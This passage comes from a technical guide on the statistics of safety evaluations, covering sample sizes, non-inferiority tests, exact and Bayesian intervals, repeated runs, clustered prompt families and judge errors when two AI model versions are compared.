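A non-inferiority test needs its own calculation, because a non-significant difference does not establish that B is as safe as A. The mistake that Cohen found in psychology is also common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports on equivalence between treatments, and the researchers made this mistake in 67 percent of them.

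Suppose that both versions really fail on 4 percent of prompts and that the margin is 1 point. The distance that matters is the distance from the true gap, here zero, to the margin. With a one-sided significance level of 5 percent, 1.645 replaces 1.96:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [pA × (1 − pA) + pB × (1 − pB)] ÷ (margin − (pB − pA))²

= 6.18 × 0.0768 ÷ 0.01² = about 4,750 prompts per version

With the 1,140 prompts that suffice to detect a halving, an equally safe B would pass only about a third of the time. Pairing reduces the number needed here too, to about 3,090 shared prompts if the two versions' failures are as strongly correlated as in the paired example. The evaluator then has to test the paired difference against the margin, whereas McNemar's test compares it with zero.

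The required number of prompts is large because a 1-point difference is small, not because the test is for non-inferiority. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018) point out in *Superiority and non-inferiority* that the calculations for superiority and non-inferiority are nearly symmetrical, and that it is a common misconception that non-inferiority trials must be much larger. An ordinary two-sided test for an improvement from 4 to 3 percent would still take about 5,300 prompts per version.

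This result depends heavily on the assumption that B is exactly as safe as A. If B is actually half a point worse, it is still within the margin but only half a point from its edge, and 80 percent power takes about 20,100 prompts per version. With 4,750, B would pass only a third of the time. But if B's true rate is 2 percent, about 400 prompts per version are enough to show that it is not worse than A by a point. A developer who expects a real improvement can therefore demonstrate non-inferiority with relatively few prompts, well before there are enough data to prove the improvement.

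### When failures are too few for the normal approximation

These formulas all rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is good with 46 failures against 23, but it becomes inaccurate when there are only a few failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should stop using confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 100 percent, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95 percent CLT intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from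 resampling the observed data, were also too narrow.

The problem is worse for safety tests because the approximation is least accurate when failure rates are low. Suppose B's true rate is 2 percent and the evaluator runs 100 prompts. The evaluator has a 13 percent chance of seeing no failures, in which case the standard formula gives an interval of zero plus or minus zero. Overall, the formula's 95 percent interval contains B's true rate only about 87 percent of the time.

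Better intervals are easy to calculate. The Wilson interval contains every failure rate that is consistent with the data, testing each rate with the standard error it implies. The Clopper-Pearson interval tests each rate with exact binomial probabilities instead. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If all rates are equally likely under the prior, the updated distribution after k failures in n prompts is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

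| 95 percent interval | No failures in 100 | 2 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (CLT) | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, since Clopper-Pearson tends to be wider than necessary.

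The classic exact method for comparing two versions on separate prompts is Fisher's test. It takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly. Its false-alarm rate never exceeds the stated level, but it has less power than the standard test. With 100 prompts per version, Fisher's test needs six failures against none to find a significant difference, two more than the standard test. In the running example, it would need roughly 1,240 prompts per version instead of 1,140.

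McNemar's test also has an exact form, with the same weakness. With five disagreements, all in one direction, its p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the versions are equally safe) is 6.25 percent, so the test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5 percent level. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorization for AI agents, applies this exact test to sets of 45 paired scenarios, where six disagreements in the same direction make a gap of 13 percentage points. It describes 45 as small in absolute terms but adequate for the large effects behind its main claims.

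Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five forms of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, using 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. With the false alarm limit set at 5 percent, the exact form's rate averaged only 2.0 percent. The three researchers prefer the "mid-p" form, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent, and it needed about 104 pairs on average to detect a 15-point difference with 80 percent power, against 113 for the exact form. In a medical study with seven disagreements in one direction and one in the other, the exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value 0.039, so the choice of form decided whether the result was significant at the 5 percent level. An evaluator should therefore choose the form before seeing the data.

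Bayesian methods directly estimate the probability that one version is safer than the other. If version A fails on four of 100 prompts and version B fails on two of 100, and all failure rates were assumed equally likely beforehand, the probability that A's true failure rate is higher than B's is about 78 percent. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals for the difference between two models were accurate at every test size.

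The usual objection to Bayesian intervals is that they depend on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested priors that did not match the true rates and found that Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than CLT intervals. But when failures are very rare, treating all rates as equally likely is a strange prior. A version with a true failure rate of 0.01 percent will probably have no failures in 2,000 prompts, and the mean of the resulting Beta distribution is then 0.05 percent, five times the true rate. A prior based on earlier versions would do better, but a developer could also choose one that makes the new model look safer than it is.

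*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses results from related tests to inform each test's estimate, so an evaluator can work with fewer than 20 data points per test. This helps when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars to run. However, a version's good results on related tests can lower its estimated failure rate on the one test where it is dangerous.

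Miller, by contrast, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem. The disagreement is small, because Miller has large tests in mind and suggests at least 1,000 questions for new ones, while Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for tests with thousands of questions and deliberately give no cut-off. For safety tests, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the theorem is reliable than the number of prompts. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 14 percent chance of producing no failures on 2,000 prompts, and the standard interval is then as useless as for a small test.

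### When there are no failures at all

A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur uses the exact calculation and finds an upper bound of 0.57 percent after no failures in 520 prompts, and 0.14 percent after none in 2,100.

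Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent or more in this way takes 299 prompts with no failures, and seven of Kaur's eight suites are large enough. Comparing a version that fails on 1 percent of prompts with one that fails on 0.5 percent takes 4,670 prompts per version. The comparison needs more prompts because both observed rates are noisy and the gap between them is smaller than the 1 percent rate to be ruled out.

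The test of a single version needs only 299 prompts partly because it limits the chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe version but does not ensure that a safe version will pass. A version with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent gets through 299 prompts without a failure only 22 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, its true rate would have to be below about 0.075 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that a version with a 0.5 percent rate is below 1 percent, an evaluator has to allow for some failures and use about 2,000 prompts. This is still far fewer than the comparison requires, since even a one-sided comparison takes 3,679 prompts for each of two versions.

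A clean result is also weaker evidence when failures are rarer. If an acceptable version fails half as often as an unsafe one, then by Kaur's formula a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the version is acceptable by about 14 when the unsafe rate is 1 percent, but by only 1.3 when it is 0.1 percent. For unsafe rates below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger sets of prompts and look for other kinds of evidence.

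## Dividing the budget between more prompts and more runs per prompt

The sample sizes so far assume that each version answers each prompt once. An evaluator can also run every prompt several times and average the results. This requires no new prompts but multiplies the number of responses to generate and judge. How much the repeats help depends on why the observed failure rate varies from one study to the next.

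### Variance between prompts and between runs

For a given version, each prompt has its own failure probability, x. One prompt might draw an unsafe response from A on nine runs in ten, and another on one run in a thousand. An observed failure rate can be too high because the evaluator happened to pick prompts with a high x, or because the version happened to fail on those prompts more often than x would suggest. The two sources of variance add up. For one response to a randomly drawn prompt,

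p × (1 − p) = Var(x) + σ²

where p is the version's failure rate, Var(x) is the variance of the failure probabilities across prompts, and σ² is the average of x × (1 − x), the variance between runs of the same prompt. Averaging K runs of each prompt divides σ² by K and leaves Var(x) as it was. Adding prompts reduces the contribution of both.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, Var(x) ÷ [p × (1 − p)]. If it is 1, every prompt either always fails or never fails, and a second run adds no information. If it is 0, all prompts are equally likely to fail, and a second run of an old prompt adds as much information as a run of a new one. The running example assumes 0.5 for both versions, so half of each version's variance lies between prompts and half between runs of the same prompt. Each half is 0.0192 for A (total 0.0384) and 0.0098 for B (total 0.0196).

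### Miller's sample-size formula

When both versions get the same prompts, the evaluator needs the variance of the difference between them. The part that comes from the choice of prompts is

ω² = Var(xA) + Var(xB) − 2 × Cov(xA, xB)

The covariance is large when the same prompts tend to make both versions fail. If the two sets of failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.7, the covariance is 0.7 × √(0.0192 × 0.0098) = 0.0096, and ω² = 0.0192 + 0.0098 − 2 × 0.0096 = 0.0098. The covariance does not reduce the variances between runs, σ²A and σ²B, because random variation in a run of A is independent of random variation in a run of B.

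With n prompts and K runs of each prompt on each version, the standard error of the average difference is √[(ω² + σ²A/K + σ²B/K) ÷ n]. As before, the true difference, δ, has to be 1.96 standard errors for significance plus 0.84 for power. Solving for n gives Miller's formula:

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (ω² + σ²A/K + σ²B/K) ÷ δ²

For the running example, σ²A is 0.0192, σ²B is 0.0098 and δ is 0.02.

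| Runs per prompt (K) | Prompts needed | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 761 | 761 |
| 2 | 477 | 954 |
| 5 | 306 | 1,530 |
| 10 | 249 | 2,490 |
| No limit | 192 | No limit |

At K = 1 this is the paired design from the previous section, and the required number of prompts is almost the same as the 767 calculated there for McNemar's test. Going from one run per prompt to five reduces the number of prompts needed by 455, while going from five to ten reduces it by only 57. At least 192 prompts are needed however many runs each one gets, because more runs don't reduce ω².

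Repeated runs also reduce the number of prompts needed for a non-inferiority test. Showing that B is less than 1 point worse than A when the two are equally safe takes about 3,090 shared prompts with one run each, or about 1,190 with five runs each.

With more than one run, a prompt's outcome is no longer simply safe or unsafe, so McNemar's test doesn't apply. The evaluator instead calculates the difference between the two versions' average scores on each prompt and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error. The bell-curve approximation needs care here because the failures may come from few prompts. In the design with 306 prompts and five runs, A should produce about 61 unsafe responses and B about 31. If the failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, as Feng and colleagues assumed, A's failures will come from only about 27 prompts and B's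 from about 14.

Evaluators often want to use an existing test, which fixes the number of prompts. The formula then gives the minimum detectable difference for a given number of runs. With HarmBench's 400 prompts and the variances above, that difference is 2.8 percentage points with one run per prompt, 1.7 with five and 1.6 with ten, and no number of runs brings it below 1.4.

If the evaluator's claim is only about the prompts on the list, ω² drops out of the formula because the choice of prompts adds no sampling error. Repeating a prompt is then as useful as adding a new one, and about 569 runs per version are enough whether they are spread over 569 prompts or 57. But most release decisions need a much broader claim than this.

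(The 1,000 questions that Miller recommends for new tests come from an example that needs 969. The example contains a slip: with the correlation of 0.5 that it assumes, ω² is 1/12, not 1/9, and the answer is about 727.)

### The best number of runs when prompts are expensive

If new prompts cost nothing, one run of each is best, because that design needs the fewest runs. But someone has to write each prompt, check that it really asks for something harmful and remove near-copies. Let c be the cost of a new prompt and r the cost of running it once on both versions, including the judging. The study costs n × (c + K × r). Since n is proportional to ω² + (σ²A + σ²B)/K, the total cost is proportional to

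ω² × c + (σ²A + σ²B) × r + ω² × r × K + (σ²A + σ²B) × c ÷ K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises as K grows and the other falls, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

K² = (σ²A + σ²B) ÷ ω² × (c ÷ r)

In the running example, (σ²A + σ²B) ÷ ω² is 2.96. Suppose a new prompt costs $2 and running it once on both versions costs 20 cents. The cost ratio is then 10, so K² = 10 × 2.96 = 29.6 and the best K is about 5. The study costs $1,674 at K = 1, $918 at K = 5 and $996 at K = 10. Any K from 3 to 10 keeps the cost within about 10 percent of the minimum, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the best K precisely. One run per prompt is the cheapest choice only if a new prompt costs less than about two thirds as much as running it once on both versions.

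The formula also allows different numbers of runs for A and B. A's results vary more, so A should ideally get about 1.4 times as many runs as B, but this would reduce the variance between runs by less than 3 percent.

Tests of AI agents are often an extreme case, because building a single task can take days. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, searched 255 candidate papers to find material for four scientific tasks, and had to reproduce a published evaluation for each task. They then ran agents on each task in 432 configurations, five times per configuration. In 42 percent of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others, and they concluded that it takes about five runs to compare configurations reliably. That conclusion applies to those four tasks, and no number of runs on them would show how the configurations compare on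 scientific tasks in general.

### Two studies with opposite advice

The size of each share of the variance has to be measured, and most measurements come from tests of ability. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used millions of scored answers to split the variance for every pair of models on a range of mathematics and programming tests. Random variation between runs usually contributed more than the choice of questions.

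The clearest case was MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error from random variation between runs was typically more than twice that from the choice of questions, so the variance was more than four times as large (the ratio in the running example is about three). In a comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from runs was about six times that from questions. Averaging over runs can therefore greatly improve a comparison. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one run, but by only 2 to 4 points if it uses pairing and averaging.

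Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend the opposite, spending a fixed budget on as many questions as possible with few runs of each, even though the agents they tested were sometimes very inconsistent. They ran AI agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and of a 50-question sample from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6 percent of questions correctly and its inconsistency accounted for 70 percent of the variance.

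They argue that if the budget allows B runs in all, the variance of an agent's score is Var(x)/n + σ²/B. The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the runs, so only using more questions (a larger n) reduces the variance. In an example where the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68 percent lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. The ratio of five is higher than any they measured, but at a ratio of one the reduction is still 65 percent.

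The two recommendations apply to different measurements. Mustahsan and colleagues measured one agent's score, which is affected by all of the variance between questions. Wang measured the difference between two models on the same questions, and this pairing cancels much of that variance. In the running example, the choice of prompts accounts for half of the variance in A's failure rate but only a quarter of the variance in the difference between A and B.

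They also assume different limits. Averaging several runs per question is the way to improve a comparison on a published benchmark, because the number of questions is fixed. If unused questions are available, the argument for using them applies equally to a paired comparison. In the running example, 1,530 runs per version give 98 percent power with 1,530 prompts run once each, 80 percent with 306 prompts run five times each, and 59 percent with 153 prompts run ten times each.

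*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested a plan that uses new questions first and, once those run out, asks the old questions in different wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance in the estimated average score. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from this plan. For safety tests, rewording also covers more of the ways users might phrase a request, but the analysis then has to treat each group of rewordings as a family of related prompts.

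An evaluator without data on the variances can start from a rule of thumb in Wang. On tests scored as right or wrong, the variance of the paired difference with one run per question is usually close to p × (1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. In the running example, p × (1 − p) is 0.0384 for A, and the variance of the paired difference is 0.0388. Wang also found that a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p described the questions' success probabilities well, and this distribution has an intraclass correlation of 0.5 for any p. Wang tested these patterns only for correct answers, not for other outcomes such as unsafe responses.

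### Measurements on refusals

There is less evidence on safety outcomes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At the highest temperature, 1.0, the five labels were not all the same for 13 to 24 percent of the requests, depending on the model.

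Larsen does not report an intraclass correlation, but the results give a rough lower limit if anything other than a refusal counts as a failure. When five runs of a prompt disagree, the variance between them is at most 0.3, which occurs with a three-to-two split. Llama 3.1 8B gave mixed labels on 23.6 percent of requests at temperature 1.0, so its average variance between runs was at most 0.071. It refused 79.3 percent of the time over all temperatures, which makes the total variance about 0.164. At least 57 percent of the variance therefore lies between prompts. The same calculation gives at least 78 percent for Gemma 3 12B and 55 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 20 percent for Qwen 3 8B, which refused most often. An intraclass correlation of 0.5 is therefore possible for Qwen 3 8B but too low for the other three models.

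The variance was also concentrated in certain topics. For Llama, 89 percent of the copyright requests had unstable labels, while none of the self-harm requests did. Repeated runs will therefore help more on some categories of harm than on others.

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because a single run matched the majority label from 20 runs only 92.5 percent of the time. This is a good reason to repeat runs if the evaluator wants to know which prompts a model fails on, but a weaker one for comparing failure rates, since the evaluator can mislabel individual prompts and still estimate the average failure rate without bias.

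Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 safety prompts repeatedly and found that models with similar scores after a few runs could have substantially different failure rates after many. But with 90 prompts and the variance of the running example, the minimum detectable difference for the wider population of prompts would be at least 2.9 points, however many times each prompt was run.

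The next table shows how much the assumed intraclass correlation matters. In every row, the failure rates are still 4 and 2 percent, and the correlation between the versions is still 0.7.

| Intraclass correlation | Prompts at K = 1 | Prompts at K = 5 | Fewest possible | Best K if a prompt costs ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 987 | 259 | 77 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 761 | 306 | 192 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 535 | 353 | 308 | 3 |

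Five runs per prompt is a reasonable choice when the intraclass correlation is unknown, since 353 prompts are then enough in all three rows.

A pilot with several runs per prompt can provide an estimate of ω², but the variance of the observed averages overstates it because it includes leftover chance from the runs. To correct for this, the evaluator has to subtract the variance between runs divided by K. With five runs in the running example, the observed differences have a variance of 0.0156, of which only 0.0098 is ω². Wang found that skipping this correction caused errors of about 70 percent on MATH500, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, and the same bias probably explains much of that drop. In a pilot for a safety test, only a handful of prompts may produce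 any failures, so the estimate of ω² will be rough even with the correction.

### Prompts from shared templates

All the formulas so far treat prompts as independent, but Kaur points out that real test suites contain many prompts generated from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. If one version has learned to refuse a template, it will probably refuse most prompts made from it, so the tenth prompt from that template adds much less information than the first.

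Suppose each family has m prompts and any two outcomes within a family have correlation ρ. The variance of the family's average is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times what it would be if the outcomes were independent. This factor is the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's two examples, ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9 with ten prompts per family and 3.4 with 25, so with 25 per family, a suite of 520 prompts would be worth only about 153 independent ones.

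Miller measured the effect on three capability benchmarks by comparing ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test where many questions refer to the same passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Given the average group sizes in the paper, these ratios imply a ρ of about 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09. A safety evaluation that translates each harmful request into ten languages has a design much like MGSM's.

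For a paired comparison, ρ has to be the correlation between the differences within a family, which may be lower than the correlation between the outcomes themselves. If a template raises both versions' failure rates by the same amount, that increase cancels out in the differences. The remaining correlation comes from templates on which one version has improved more than the other.

If this correlation is 0.1 in the running example, with one run per prompt, families of ten raise the requirement from 761 prompts to about 1,450, in 145 families. Larger families reduce the number of templates needed, but never below 76. Writing more templates is better than filling in the same ones again.

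Clustering also makes repeated runs less useful. Averaging over runs reduces the random variation between them, but not the variance shared by prompts in the same family. With families of ten prompts, going from one run per prompt to five lowers the number of prompts required from about 1,450 to about 990, a reduction of 32 percent, compared with 60 percent for independent prompts.

After the study, the evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error without estimating ρ. The evaluator subtracts the overall average difference from each prompt's difference and adds up the results within each family. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared family totals, divided by the number of prompts. It is unreliable with only a few families.

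The right way to group the data when computing a confidence interval depends on the claim. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each, and estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95 percent interval for this ratio was 15 to 30 when the data were grouped by prompt and 6 to 78 when they were grouped by model. The second interval is wider because it treats the 19 models as a sample, which a claim about providers requires. When comparing two particular versions, the relevant groups are the families of prompts and, in a red-team trial, also the attempts of each red-teamer.

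### Counting runs as prompts

Several runs of one prompt are also a cluster, with m equal to K. With five runs per prompt and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 500 responses from 100 prompts are worth about 167 independent ones. As the number of runs grows, the responses to one prompt approach the worth of 1 ÷ ρ independent responses, which is two here. The same limit applies when a model judges one item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

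If an evaluator treats every run as a separate prompt in an ordinary test, the standard error will be too small. Suppose two versions are equally safe, each is tested on different prompts, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5. The test will find a significant difference in 26 percent of studies with five runs per prompt and 40 percent with ten, instead of the intended 5 percent. Using the same prompts for both versions removes some of the variance that the standard error leaves out, but the false-alarm rate with ten runs is still about 17 percent.

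Mustahsan and colleagues warn against pooling runs, but one of the formulas they recommend makes this mistake by dividing by the total number of runs. GPT-4o with search got 63.5 percent of answers right on FRAMES, over 50 questions with 64 runs each. The formula gives a margin of ±1.7 points for this result. They report a margin of ±11.8 points, which is consistent with a calculation from the 50 question averages.

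The 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how the problem can arise in a developer's report. Counting each prompt once, Kaur calculates an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the four flagged prompts out of 328. But someone could also use all 1,640 responses, five per prompt, as the sample size. Suppose two of the five responses to each flagged prompt were harmful, or eight in total. If the 1,640 responses were independent, the failure rate per response would be 0.49 percent, with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. The standard error is 0.24 points when calculated from the 328 prompt averages.

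The card mentions that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were bad. If a report gave the number of failures for each prompt, readers could calculate either rate with the right margin of error. Kaur asks developers to state at least the number of responses per prompt and either the intraclass correlation or the effective sample size.

### Why temperature zero is no cure

Miller advises against reducing variance by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word. Suppose a model's chances of answering correctly on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across the questions. At the normal temperature, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between runs, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half, and otherwise always gets it wrong.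 The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now between questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it.

Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed the main source of variation from randomness between runs to the choice of questions, while the total variation stayed about the same.

Lowering the temperature can also change the failure rate. If B fails 2 percent of the time on every prompt, the most likely response to each prompt is safe, and a test at temperature zero may find no failures. Users who run B at its normal temperature would still see 20,000 unsafe responses per million. Testing at temperature zero can also overstate the failure rate, since a prompt that fails 60 percent of the time at B's normal temperature may fail every time. Messing notes that in models that reason at length before answering,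 always taking the most likely word can lock in an early choice that doesn't reflect the model's usual range of answers.

Temperature zero also doesn't make a model fully repeatable. In Larsen's tests, five runs at temperature zero produced identical text for 73 percent of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and only 18 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B. The text probably varied because of small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations. Labels still changed on 5 to 12 percent of prompts, partly because the judge sometimes gave identical responses different labels.

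An evaluator can remove the variance between runs without changing the model's behaviour if the answer is a single word and the developer gives access to the model's word probabilities. The evaluator can then read the prompt's failure probability, x, directly instead of estimating it from runs. Miller recommends this for multiple-choice tests, but most safety tests judge whole responses, which requires sampling. The evaluator should sample at the temperature that users will get. If a product runs at temperature zero, the evaluator should test it there, and can then spend nearly the whole budget on new prompts.

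## Allowing for errors by the judge that scores the responses

The sample sizes so far assume that the judge scores every response correctly. When failures are rare, even a judge that is right about 98 percent of the time can nearly double the number of prompts needed. If the judge makes more mistakes on one version than on the other, the comparison can be biased, and adding prompts will not remove that bias.

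### From the true failure rate to the observed one

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags as unsafe. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. If a version's true failure rate is p, the judge correctly flags TPR × p of all responses and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p), so

observed failure rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

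Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones. A's observed rate is then 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.96 = 5.52 percent, and B's is 3.76 percent. More than half of the responses flagged for B are safe.

If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, subtracting one equation from the other gives

observed difference = (TPR − FPR) × (pA − pB)

The 2-point difference shrinks to 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 points. The false flags also add variance, and the unpaired design now needs

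n = 7.85 × (0.0552 × 0.9448 + 0.0376 × 0.9624) ÷ 0.0176² = about 2,240 prompts per version

instead of 1,140. An evaluator who ignores the judge's errors and stays with 1,140 has 52 percent power. The table shows how much each kind of error contributes.

| Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Observed rates, A and B | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.00% and 2.00% | 1,140 |
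| 90% | 0% | 3.60% and 1.80% | 1,270 |
| 100% | 2% | 5.92% and 3.96% | 1,920 |
| 90% | 2% | 5.52% and 3.76% | 2,240 |
| 90% | 10% | 13.20% and 11.60% | 6,660 |

False flags increase the required sample size more than missed failures do, because nearly all responses are safe, so there are many more chances to make them. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent takes about 47,000 prompts per version with a perfect judge, but about 1.6 million with a judge that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe responses.

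Real judges can be much worse than this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) chose a combination of judges that misses 16.4 percent of unsafe responses and flags 37.9 percent of safe ones, the best balance among the candidates it tested. Jailbroken responses are unusually hard to judge, and the benchmark deliberately accepts more false flags to keep misses low. That trade-off suits deciding whether one system is dangerous, but comparing two fairly safe versions calls for fewer false flags, even if misses increase. With the benchmark's error rates, the observed rates in the running example would be 39.7 and 38.8 percent, and the comparison would need about 44,800 prompts per version.

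Judge errors also reduce the benefit of pairing. If the judge errs independently on the two responses to a prompt, the disagreement rate rises from 3.9 to 7.4 percent, and McNemar's test needs about 1,870 shared prompts instead of 767. Pairing then saves about a sixth of the prompts instead of a third. The saving is larger if the judge tends to err on the same prompts for both versions.

### When the judge errs more on one version

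If the judge's error rates differ between the two versions, they can create an apparent difference between equally safe versions, whereas equal error rates only make a real difference harder to detect. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, yet the observed rates are 46 and 60 percent. It follows that the judge catches 76 percent of unsafe responses and flags 16 percent of safe ones on the first system, and 90 and 30 percent on the second. Checking that a judge is equally accurate on both versions is therefore not enough, because the rates at which it misses unsafe responses and flags safe ones can still differ between versions.

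Much smaller differences in the judge's false-positive rate matter when failures are rare. In the running example, if the judge still flags 2 percent of A's safe responses but flags 3.8 percent of B's, the observed gap disappears. If two versions both fail on 4 percent of prompts, and the judge's false-positive rates are 2 and 3 percent, their observed failure rates differ by about 1 point, which uses up a 1-point non-inferiority margin. A larger sample makes a wrong conclusion more likely, because this spurious difference would be statistically significant in 16 percent of studies with 1,140 prompts per version and 82 percent of studies with 10,000.

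Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often scored Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence that judges favour responses from their own model. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared two judges with human labels on five models and found that one judge's agreement with the human labels was especially low on DeepSeek and Qwen3.

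Two versions from the same developer probably resemble each other more than DeepSeek resembles Claude, so the judge's error rates on them should be more similar. But developers often change the features of responses that confuse judges. For example, a new version may stop refusing outright and instead explain at length what it can safely help with, and a judge that reacts to dangerous-sounding words will flag more of its safe responses.

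### Choosing a judge and its instructions

Messing measured how much a safety score depends on the judge, using AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Four models answered 36 prompts, giving a small sample of 141 responses after three refusals were dropped. Three judge models scored the responses under several wordings of the instructions. About 94 percent of the responses were safe, and the judges mostly disagreed about the rest.

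Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the estimated score. Another 16.7 percent came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4 percent from wordings that affected some judges more than others. Messing projected that, compared with one judge and one wording, three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every judgement eight times would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost of one judge with one wording.

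These shares describe the uncertainty of a single score. If one judge is equally strict with A and B, most of that strictness cancels in the comparison. A judge's tendency to be stricter with one version than the other doesn't cancel, and Messing's model leaves that interaction out. The analysis also has no human labels, so it can show that judges disagree but not which of them is right.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the judge fixed and changed only its instructions. Six models each responded once to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the responses under 12 wordings of the instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way, but half asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and half for an overall verdict. The table shows some of the resulting failure rates.

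| Instructions to the judge | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, first wording | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Claim by claim, third wording | 33.3% | 21.1% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Overall verdict, first wording | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 4.5% |

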